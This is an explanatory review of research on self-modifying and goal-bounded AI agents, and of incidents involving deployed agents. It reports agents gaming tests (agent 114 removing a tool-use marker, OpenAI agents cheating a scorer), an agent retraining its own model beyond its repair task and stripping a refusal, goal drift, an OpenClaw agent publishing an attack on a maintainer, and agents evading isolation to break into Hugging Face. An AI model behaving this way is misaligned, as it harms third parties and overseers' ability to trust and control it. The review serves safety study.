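An acceptance rule that measures the time-limited score perfectly will approve all ten edits, because each one raises that score. By the end, the agent has lost half of what it could do. This can happen without an adversary or an agent that games the test. The proof shows that such a sequence is possible, but not how common it is. A later test with a long enough time limit would reveal the loss, so varying the test occasionally gives an operator some protection that a fixed test doesn't.

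### An insecure instruction passed to successors

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, could pass a hidden flaw to every later version of itself, even when people built those versions from clean source code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether self-modifying coding agents could inherit flaws in a similar way.

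After Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had evolved on a contaminated benchmark, its instructions included a directive to turn off a security check that confirms a website's identity. Later versions frequently left the check out of code for ordinary tasks that gave no reason to omit it. Without the check, someone who intercepts the connection could pose as the website.

The flaw often survived when the researchers then evolved the agent on a clean benchmark, and it could also survive a general security benchmark. Code without the check still works on a legitimate website, so a benchmark that rewards working code gives the agent no reason to remove the instruction.

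The outcome was far from certain, unlike with Thompson's compiler, and many combinations of flaw, benchmark and model did not produce it. The Darwin Gödel Machine was affected only after Roesner and Kohno altered one of its internal prompts. The original prompt, which asks for general improvements to the agent and discourages fixes for particular problems, seems to have protected it.

The damage lasted because each version of the agent started from the one before. An agent that did the same contaminated jobs and then discarded its edits would have written some bad code, but only on those jobs. More rounds of self-improvement didn't reliably repair the damage, so an operator can't count on an agent with a standing goal of self-improvement to correct its own early mistakes.

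### What remains after restoring a file

A person who found that insecure instruction could delete it, because it was a line of text. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that such a fix is easy only for some parts of an agent. She divides a persistent agent into five layers. The developer sets the first two, which are the original training and the later training that teaches a model how to behave. The other three are the self-description file, memory and weights, which can change while the agent is in use.

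People can compare a self-description file with yesterday's version and put the old one back. The effect of a stored memory is harder to judge, and a change to the weights is harder still to inspect or undo. Tallam combines these differences into a score for how hard a layer is to govern:

g = μ × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe one. All four range from 0 to 1.

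| Layer | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description file | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values to illustrate the idea and didn't measure them. The reversibility values are questionable. An operator who saves a copy of the memory or the weights every night can restore last week's copy as easily as a file. With r = 0.95, the score for memory drops from 0.61 to about 0.05. It is hard, though, to remove only the bad lessons and keep a week of useful ones. A standing self-improver's purpose is to accumulate useful lessons, so its operator has more to lose from a full rollback than a task agent's operator does.

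The layers also affect one another. An agent with an altered self-description file may store different memories, and these remain after somebody restores the file. Tallam calls this a ratchet because the longer people wait to reverse a change, the less the reversal achieves.

She tested this on an agent that used the model GPT-4.1 mini. Its original self-description contained instructions to be careful and admit uncertainty, while an edited version contained instructions to be brief and decisive. The agent then gave advice on five awkward jobs, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a customer's system. A second model from the same family rated the answers from 1 to 7.

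| Self-description file | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with the current file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up under the edited file | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up under the edited file | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edited file had raised the rating for decisive style by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the file was back to normal:

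(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two thirds of the shift (0.68) remained after the rollback. The fraction varied by rating, from 0.65 for the tendency to act at once to 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. With only five jobs, a one-point change on one answer would move the 0.68 by 0.04.

More seriously, the experiment doesn't show what caused the remaining shift. While the memory was building up, a simulated user kept telling the agent that the team hated long analysis and wanted fast, confident answers with few caveats. An agent whose file had never been edited might have stored the same requests and become just as decisive. Tallam didn't test such an agent, so the edit may have contributed a lot to the remaining shift or nothing. It's also debatable whether the shift is a fault, since the simulated user had asked for it.

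In a second experiment, Tallam used ten jobs and small models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The memory this time was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the jobs. She measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the unedited agent's answer. On average, 78% of the movement remained after the rollback for one model and 80% for the other.

These figures are even harder to attribute to the edit. The memory was written in advance and was the same regardless of the file's contents, so the restored agent got exactly the input it would have got if its file had never been edited. Any remaining difference must have come from the 50 extra items or from chance. Tallam accepts that the experiment can't separate a lasting effect of the memory from the ordinary effect of a changed prompt, and plans a larger study with more comparisons.

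The practical lesson is the same whatever the cause. If a memory is making an agent more likely to give hasty advice, restoring the self-description file won't fix the problem, and the file will look normal to anyone who checks it.

### What a self-edit can break

These experiments contain several kinds of breakage, and it helps to sort them by what the agent loses.

| What is lost | Observed example | What remained available |
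|---|---|---|
| A capability | A hyperagent's accuracy on paper decisions fell from 61% to 52% | The agent's own records and earlier versions |
| A safeguard | Agents stopped checking the identity of websites | Earlier versions, if somebody notices the loss |
| The means of repair | Edits left an agent unable to run or to edit code | An outer program with other agents to fall back on |

Lost capabilities are the best-documented problem. Pu and colleagues describe tests of two self-improving systems in which edits to shared instructions or files interfered with jobs the agent had done before or hadn't yet seen. Adding skills can also make it harder for an agent to find the right one. Such losses are easy to undo if somebody notices them, but ordinary software tests miss many. In one experiment that Pu and colleagues cite, a project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the revisions that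 changed a coding agent's behaviour, while tests designed to catch such changes rejected 59.9%.

A lost safeguard is harder to notice because the agent may do its job as well as before, or better. Shao and colleagues saw this in agents that stopped refusing harmful requests after self-training or with memories of past work. Agent 114 removed a different kind of safeguard, a marker that let people see whether the agent had really used its tools, and its score went up.

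Mild cases of an agent losing the means to repair itself are routine, though this sounds like the most serious failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent for the ability to edit code and discards those that fail. In the experiment where models altered their own weights, some of the smaller models broke themselves. Roesner and Kohno found that weaker models produced broken patches when trying to improve the Darwin Gödel Machine. None of this did lasting harm, because a program or a person outside the agent still had a working version.

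It would be much worse for an agent to damage that outside help, for instance by deleting the archive or altering the program that restores earlier versions. No agent did this in these experiments, but they could hardly have done so, since the researchers had put those things beyond their reach. Agent 114 came closest, because the test for telling a repaired agent from a faulty one no longer worked on it, although every earlier version was still in the archive.

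## Experiments on whether bounded goals keep agents bounded

The agents that rewrote their own code did so because researchers had built them to. An operator might reasonably expect an agent with a finite job not to modify itself, and a few experiments bear on that expectation. Others test whether a cap on reward stops an agent from pursuing it indefinitely, and whether an agent keeps to the goal it receives.

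### A repair job that replaced the model

In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported that a coding agent had retrained its own model during an ordinary repair job. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a setup in which one model powered both the coding agent and an application the agent maintained. The model had open weights, so whoever ran it could also alter it.

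The application translated plain English requests into "kelp", a query language Irregular had made up. It initially scored 0% on held-out test queries. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The request didn't mention training.

While trying to fix somebody else's query tool, the agent traced the fault to the shared model. It fine-tuned the model (trained it further on selected examples) and deployed the new version. The application and every new instance of the coding agent then ran on it, so the agent had produced its own successor.

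In Gallow's milk delivery example, redesigning its own mind would only delay the agent. Here the agent's own model was the faulty part, so fixing the fault meant editing itself. The agent didn't need any drive towards self-improvement to do this, and may have treated the weights as just another of the application's files.

The job had a subject and a fairly clear end, but the instructions didn't limit which components the agent could change. Training is a normal way to improve a model's output, and an engineer with the same tools might have done the same. The experiment therefore shows how an agent may fill a gap in its instructions, but not that it would have ignored an explicit ban on changing the model.

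Irregular found that an agent's surroundings strongly affected whether it proposed fine-tuning. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. More capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the project files hinted at training, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The study's summary gives the direction of these effects but no percentages, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary maintenance agent would do this.

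Besides the lasting effects involving kelp, the updated model could absorb sensitive information during training and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Irregular also showed that self-modification could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that shared the weights.

These demonstrations show that such damage is possible, but not that it usually happens. They do fit the earlier finding that training on harmless coding problems can weaken a model's refusals. An operator who checked only whether the kelp queries now worked would have concluded that the repair had succeeded. The agent would have finished its job and stopped, as a task agent should, but the new weights would have stayed in use.

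### A capped reward and a button that collects it

Irregular's agent had a bounded job but plenty of freedom in how to do it. Another way to bound an agent is to cap its total reward, so that exploiting the reward soon brings no further gain. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* on small agents learning to move through a grid.

In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earned a reward close to 1 for a quick solution and nothing if it ran out of time. Metoyer added a second reward modelled on hunger. The agent had three "needs" (to see something new, to pick something up and to open something), each a number between 0 and 1 that grew with time. Doing one of these things reduced the matching need, and the agent earned a reward for the reduction.

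The combined pressure of the needs, called the drive, is the sum of their squares:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

reward for a step = D before the step − D after it

Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, so the total is the starting drive minus the final drive. Since the drive can't go below zero, the agent can't earn more than 0.75 this way.

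Metoyer then gave some agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start gives the full reward of 0.75. Suppose each need then grows by 1/160 per step and the agent does nothing to reduce it for 16 steps. Each need reaches 0.1 and the drive reaches 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03 in reward. A second press restores that 0.03, but further presses can't raise the total above 0.75.

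The agent therefore has good reason to press the button and then solve the task anyway. In all 200 grid layouts that Metoyer checked at this rate of growth, pressing once and then walking the shortest route earned at least 1.47 after discounting later rewards, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. A perfect maximiser would press once or twice and then fetch the key.

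The learning agents didn't do this. With the button available, they learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second grid task, which had a locked door and a ball, in none of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

### Why the learner failed

The records don't support the obvious explanation that the agents became addicted to the button. Metoyer trained them with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the button on about 14% of steps. The trained agents typically pressed it on only 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew at the slower rate, and on 19% to 27% when needs grew at the faster rate.

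The agents' behaviour was close to random overall. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%, and most episodes ran nearly to the time limit. Yet their needs stayed low, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum they could earn by satisfying them. Metoyer, who first expected the agents to learn the task and then lose the ability to do it, concludes that they never learned it.

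This probably happened because the button removed the intermediate rewards. Normally the agent gets a reward for picking up the key and another for opening the door, which guides it towards the goal. If it has just reset its needs to zero, neither action reduces a need, so neither earns a reward. The remaining reward comes at the end of a sequence that a random agent rarely completes.

That explanation is incomplete, because agents with no needs did better. They solved the key-and-door task in 11 of 20 runs using only the task reward. Agents with needs but no button solved it in all 20, and agents with both solved it in 1. The signal helped considerably when agents couldn't satisfy it themselves, but when they could, they did worse than agents without it. Metoyer limits this claim to one task and one setting of the learning algorithm, because in another setting the agents with only the task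 reward also failed.

A small charge for pressing the button was enough to restore the task:

| Cost of each press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents typically pressed about 27 times in a 627-step episode, losing roughly 0.27 in reward. At a penalty of 0.1, the same number of presses would have lost them 2.7, far more than they could ever gain from the needs. Metoyer hadn't expected the 0.1 penalty to work. In a simplified version of the grid, a perfect agent stops pressing once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, so the learners kept pressing at a penalty close to the point where pressing stops being worthwhile. No run tested penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exact penalty at which the learners stop is unknown.

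The argument about repeated checks also relied on a penalty, but it concerned an agent that chose perfectly. The best strategy for Metoyer's agents was harmless, and they failed because they didn't find it. Even if a designer proves that an exploit isn't worthwhile under a bounded reward, a learning agent may still use it, so the designer has to test the agent too.

### From grid worlds to language models

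Metoyer's agents began with no knowledge and learned everything from two million steps of trial and error in a world with seven actions. A language model already knows a lot about doors and keys, and someone could tell it to fetch the key, so it wouldn't have to find the goal by chance. It usually isn't learning from rewards while it does a job, so this failure can't arise in the same way in an agent with fixed weights.

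The experiment bears more directly on how developers train such agents, which includes reinforcement learning. An agent that improves by retraining on a score could run into the same trouble if it can raise the score easily. Metoyer describes related work by Çağatan and Zhao, who trained language-model agents on text versions of small safety puzzles. Reinforcement learning locked these agents into strategies that earned nearby rewards before they had discovered safer ones, and encouraging more varied behaviour didn't fix this. In one puzzle, though, the exploit did score higher, so the agents weren't making a mistake by the standard of their reward.

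Roland Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested language models more directly in *BioBlue*. They gave models a simple ongoing text task, such as keeping a quantity near a target level by choosing an amount at each step. This goal is bounded in one sense, because too much is as bad as too little, but it has no end, because the model has to keep managing the quantity for as long as the simulation runs.

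The models generally understood the goal and often kept the balance at first. In some runs they later began to increase the quantity as if more were always better, and they rarely recovered. When they had two quantities to balance, they sometimes attended to one and neglected the other. These failures occurred particularly when the task involved several or competing objectives. Other runs stayed on target to the end.

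Pihlakas and colleagues argue that confusion alone doesn't explain the models' errors, because it would produce errors in every direction and these resembled maximising. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the errors took that form. A model that reads a long record of its own recent choices may continue whatever pattern it finds there, and a few increases in a row are an easy pattern to continue. If so, shortening the record might help more than rewording the goal. Either way, a short trial of a standing agent could end before these errors begin.

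### Holding on to an assigned goal

Agents have also imitated their earlier behaviour in experiments on goal drift, which is an agent's departure over time from its original goal. An agent that drifts may stop following an instruction that limits its work, such as "edit only the billing folder".

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of an imaginary investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the simulation made these goals conflict. Each quarter the agent received prices and bought or sold shares, while news stories and emails from people connected with the fund argued for the other goal. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change goals.

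The researchers first ran each agent without pressure and recorded what fraction of its available money it invested in the correct stocks. They measured drift as the drop in that fraction under pressure. For example, an agent that invested 90% correctly without pressure and 50% with it would score 0.4. Comparing each agent with its own baseline avoids mistaking poor investing for drift.

When the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. So they drifted in both directions, though more easily towards protecting the environment.

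Some of this drift may have been a reasonable reading of the job, since a fund manager who hears from unhappy stakeholders might well conclude that the fund's priorities have changed. Arike and colleagues therefore also tried a stronger instruction, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its only one and that it should completely ignore the competing goal. Drift fell significantly for every model. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

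In another version of the test, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily as a means to another, for example building up the fund's profits before turning to emissions. This resembles a task agent improving its tools before starting the job. The agent then had to notice that the first stage was over and switch back. Drift was stronger when the first stage was longer. Arike and colleagues treat this as an early sign of an agent adopting a means as an end, which would matter a lot if the means were self-improvement. But an agent can also fail to switch because it is copying its own past trades, and they found that agents became more prone to this as the record grew.

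Neither goal in this experiment was bounded, since an agent can always make more profit. The study tests whether agents keep an assigned goal, bounded or not. The result favors task agents only because they usually finish before the record gets long.

### Drift taken over from another agent

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with models released up to late 2025. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all of them except the old GPT-4o mini stayed on the profit goal, apart from minor fluctuations. This result alone doesn't show that later models have solved the problem.

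The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal. They handed its record and portfolio to a newer model for ten more quarters, with instructions that still named profit as the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted on their own, generally continued in the direction GPT-4o mini had taken. Versions that reason at length before answering did better, but some identified the right goal and still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

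In a harder version, GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters following a temporary goal of cutting emissions and then failed to switch back properly. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned the fund to the correct goal within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the other models invested new money in profitable companies but kept the old environmental shares.

This could mean that the models had partly adopted the wrong goal, or only that they had failed to sell the wrong shares they inherited. When the fund is fully invested, the drift score equals the fraction of its money in the wrong companies. Suppose an agent inherits $100 million of the wrong shares and receives $10 million a quarter. If it invests all the new money correctly but sells nothing, half the fund is still in the wrong shares after ten quarters, and its score is 0.5.

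Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings and the models had recovered in other settings. Wording mattered for some models. GPT-5 mini recovered fully under the explicit instruction but struggled when the researchers left out the requirement to use the whole budget, including shares already held.

An agent can also keep pursuing its earlier goal after its instructions change. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers changed the goal in its standing instructions to cutting emissions, editing the original text without sending a message about the change. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length first. Tallam similarly warned that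 correcting an agent's instructions may not undo the influence of its record.

Menon and colleagues found that a simpler test of obedience didn't predict which models would drift. They gave each model one goal in its standing instructions and then a contrary one in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions every time, which fits their performance elsewhere. Qwen3-235B followed them the next most often, although it was among the quickest to pick up another agent's drift. Models that had resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B usually obeyed the user.

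The main experiments used ten runs per condition, and results often varied between runs of the same model. In a smaller set of experiments, agents ranked patients in a simulated emergency room, and the results suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. So the study gives good reason to test agents on records that contain mistakes, but it doesn't provide a general rate of inherited drift.

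Ordinary software work shows a milder form of inheritance. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) took 100 sequences of three maintenance jobs from real Python projects. Agents did each later job twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and it was lower in all ten combinations of coding system and model.

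Most of the trouble came from earlier tests that the agents had left failing, and less of it came from code that was harder to maintain. The agents in this study worked on other people's projects, but a coding agent's own tools are also software, and an agent with a standing goal of self-improvement has only those tools to build on.

### Evidence that bounds help

Some of the same experiments also show bounds working. In Metoyer's study, agents with no reset button could try to farm the reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. Under one setting of the algorithm, none of 60 agents with the capped reward did so at the growth rate tested. When every pick-up instead earned a fixed reward with no cap, all 20 agents farmed it, at about 297 pick-ups an episode.

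The cap gave less protection under another common setting, which rescales how much better or worse than expected each action did before the agent learns from it. At the same growth rate, 27 of 60 agents with the capped reward farmed it, although this earned less than solving the task. This may be because rescaling makes small gains count as much as large ones, though Metoyer hadn't predicted the effect. Agents in the second grid task did no lasting farming under either setting.

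The most direct evidence for bounds in training comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", they changed how far ahead an action's results count in an agent's training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for good results that follow later, so an agent can learn to use its first step to set up a trick that earns reward in its second. A person watching may not understand the first step well enough to object.

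In MONA, training rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it looks like a good step towards the goal. The overseer may think far ahead, but the agent gets no extra reward if a plan the overseer didn't foresee happens to work, so it gains nothing from an action whose only advantage is to set up a trick several steps later.

Farquhar and colleagues tried it in three environments:

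- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model assessed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training led the first step to pass on information that the overseer didn't want used, in a form the overseer wouldn't recognise.
- An agent in a grid world pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched to stop it after the first. Ordinary training led it to block the camera and push in more.

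MONA largely prevented these tricks without requiring the researchers to detect or predict them. Ordinary training in the same environments did produce the tricks, so this is much stronger evidence than a single well-behaved agent would be. However, the environments were small and built to contain an exploit, and automated judgements replaced those of a human overseer.

The method also prevents the agent from learning good long-term plans that begin with a step the overseer doesn't recognise as useful. The agent can still learn tricks that pay off within a single step. In Irregular's experiment, an overseer might have seen "retrain the model on correct kelp queries" as a sensible repair and approved it without noticing the lost refusal.

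MONA limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, but does not limit how long the agent's goal lasts. An agent with a standing goal of self-improvement could be trained this way, with each self-edit rewarded according to an overseer's judgment of it. The agent would then have less reason to choose an edit because it makes a later test easier to pass. It could still drift over many edits, because the overseer judges each one separately.

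### The comparison still to be made

None of these experiments compared the same model on a finite task and on a standing goal of self-improvement, with all else equal. Irregular's agent had a finite task, which was to make a repair. The trading agents had goals with no natural end, but they weren't told to improve themselves. The experiments therefore don't show whether a standing goal of self-improvement would have made the agents' failures worse, or by how much.

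Researchers could adapt Irregular's setup to test this. One group of agents would be told to correct the kelp queries and stop, and another to keep improving themselves, with the same model, tools and application. Only half of each group would have permission to alter the model. By counting how often agents changed the weights or tried to get round the restriction, the researchers could separate the effect of an endless goal from the effect of being allowed to self-edit.

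These experiments would need many runs. If 10% of the agents with a finite job replaced the model and 20% of those with a standing goal did, an experiment would need about 200 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With ten runs in each group, a result of one replacement against two could easily be due to chance.

Running time would also complicate the result. An agent that runs for a week has more opportunity to do damage than one that finishes in an hour, so the researchers would have to report unwanted edits both per hour and in total. If the hourly rates were equal, the agent with a standing goal would still make more unwanted edits over the week, but an operator could prevent most of them with a time limit. If the standing goal also raised the hourly rate, a time limit would solve only part of the problem.

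## Observations of deployed agents

In the experiments, researchers set the agent's goal and recorded what it did. Deployed agents may run for weeks with little supervision, and they deal with people who never agreed to take part in a trial.

### How an OpenClaw agent persists

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, traces OpenClaw to a weekend project that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It took its present name in late January 2026, and by late April it had more than three million monthly users. It runs on the operator's own computer, where it can run commands and edit files, and it takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. The operator chooses which company's language model it uses.

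A language model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw relies on a timer and a folder of text files. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw by default sent the agent a message every 30 minutes with instructions to read a checklist, follow it, and reply with a fixed code if nothing needed attention. The message also included an instruction not to resume tasks from earlier conversations, so the timer alone didn't create an endless goal. An operator could create one by writing it into the checklist, and could also ask the agent to keep the checklist up to date.

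OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later design in which the half-hourly check is an ordinary scheduled job that the operator can edit or delete. While running a job, the agent can rewrite that job's notes but not those of other jobs.

Once activated, the agent can by default take any number of steps. OpenClaw can ask the operator to approve risky commands, but Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that most users choose automatic approval.

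The folder holds the agent's operating rules, its self-description file and its memory. The agent writes daily notes, and a background process called "dreaming" scores recent material and moves the most useful parts into long-term memory. In May 2026, dreaming was off by default in OpenClaw. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, it is now on by default, leaves out material from untrusted sources and keeps a diary for people to review. Under the default settings, an agent therefore revises its own long-term memory on a schedule.

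OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default self-description file, ends with "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." It also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but this is only text, and an agent may fail to follow it.

An OpenClaw agent has a continuing goal, but by default that goal is not to improve itself. An operator could make self-improvement its goal with a one-sentence instruction.

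Some agents do use these files. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) examined the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and selected three agents whose activity had machine signatures that ruled out a human author. She found that they described their own setup and limits, drew conclusions from them and changed their configuration accordingly. Some of the changes she found on Moltbook look sensible. For example, agents checked memories and downloaded skills using a method that Islamic scholars use to authenticate sayings of the Prophet, which traces each saying through a chain of sources. Lewis chose her cases because they were clear examples, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

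### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request with a small change meant to make the library faster. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted on 12 February that the change addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

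In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the incident, Shambaugh explains why he rejected the code. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in every new code contribution, to limit the work for volunteer reviewers. He had also set this problem aside for a beginner to learn on, and had spent longer writing it up than fixing it would have taken. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

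The agent's post was about 1,100 words long and mixed research on Shambaugh with invented details. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he never wrote, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. The agent published an apology within the same 59-hour stretch of activity but left the attack online. Restoring an earlier version of the agent couldn't undo this harm, because people had already read the post and repeated its claims.

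The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a kind of social experiment, according to AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a copy of one of Shambaugh's later posts. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

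The operator told the agent to schedule its own reminders and to blog about its work, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. After the agent reported criticism of the post, they told it to "act more professional". They kept it running for six more days and didn't explain why.

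Rathbun's goal had no end, since there will always be another bug in scientific software. The agent was also free to edit its own instructions, but its goal was to improve other people's programs, so it did not strictly have a standing goal of self-improvement.

### Shambaugh's three explanations

Shambaugh weighed three explanations for the attack and gave each a probability.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
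|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have done by hand | The operator is anonymous, and nobody can verify their account |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% | They could message the agent throughout and may have wanted attention | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't suit a troll |
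| A person posed as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and one study attributed 54% of Moltbook activity to people posing as bots | The posts had strong signs of AI writing |

These are one person's estimates about an attack on himself, though he sets out the evidence against his own view.

Shambaugh's 75% covers two possible histories. The operator may have written a combative self-description file, or the file may have become combative as the agent edited it. Shambaugh thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between the two. He doesn't divide the 75% between them, so it is not the probability that the agent's edits made the file combative.

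He also argues that the distinction matters little to potential victims, because if an agent can reach this state by accident, somebody could easily produce the same behaviour on purpose. He is right about the victims, but the two cases call for different precautions. A check before launch could catch a combative file that the operator wrote, but only later checks could catch one that the agent had made combative.

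### Where the combative lines came from

Rathbun's self-description file began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It also contained instructions not to "stand down" if the agent was right, not to let humans or AI bully it, and to "Champion Free Speech". The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared or changed.

Shambaugh gives several reasons to suspect self-editing. The default file encourages it, many of the lines read like AI writing, and the operator claims to have given little guidance. Early on, the agent had also spent time on Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas from other agents' posts. But other lines look human-written. One contains "Your a" for "You're a", and the line about free speech misspells "amendment". So a person probably wrote at least part of one of the two lines that the operator couldn't date.

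Another possible source of some of the AI-sounding lines is OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which includes a prompt that users can paste in to make their agent rewrite its file. The prompt has rules about strong opinions, brevity, humour and swearing, and six lines in Rathbun's file closely match it. For example, one instruction in the prompt is to speak up "If I'm about to do something dumb", and Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so". The pronouns are swapped, as they would be if the agent had rewritten the instruction from its own point of view.

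If that happened, the agent edited its own file, but at the operator's request and perhaps all at once, so this would not be a case of drift. However, the prompt may not have been public before the incident, and it contains nothing like the lines about standing down or free speech.

By July 2026, the OpenClaw default included the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." Rathbun's file had no such rule, and its absence may have mattered as much as anything in the file. If the February default included the rule, either a person or the agent removed it. The operator's habit of telling the agent to respond without asking would have had an effect similar to the rule's absence.

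Dated copies of the file, a record of who made each change, session transcripts and the name of the model used in each session could settle some of this. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends but does not require keeping a version history of the folder. OpenClaw's record of tracked writes to memory files keeps only the latest write, so it may identify a later session than the one in which the trouble began. These pages describe the software months after the incident, and the February version may have kept different records.

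If a dated history showed that "Don't stand down" first appeared in a session without operator messages, that would be strong evidence that the agent added the line itself, but it wouldn't show that the line caused the attack. To test that, a researcher could present the same rejection to the agent 100 times with the line and 100 times without it, then compare how often it wrote an attack. The test should also include the agent's memories, since Tallam's rollback experiment suggests that they can sustain a style after someone restores the file. The drift explanation for Rathbun remains plausible but unproven, because nobody can properly test it without the old versions of the file and the memories.

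### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of their hacking ability. Their task was finite, since the test gave them problems to solve and a program scored their answers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI on the investigation.

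According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers. This is an inference about their motive, but it fits the rest of their behaviour.

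The agents therefore had a reason to attack even without an endless goal or a change to their own code. Like agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, they tried to get a score without doing the work it was meant to measure. The test was finite, but that did not limit which systems the agents would interfere with before it ended. The isolation should have set that limit, but it failed.

The message board also let agents build on one another's work. Joint work like this can continue after any one agent stops, so a time limit on each agent wouldn't necessarily limit the group.

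The incident shows that a finite task isn't enough to make an agent safe, but not that finite tasks are generally as dangerous as open-ended ones. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so the harmful act was close to their assigned task, and few operators run 1,200 agents on one test. An agent that books flights has much less reason to attack another company and fewer skills or tools for doing so.

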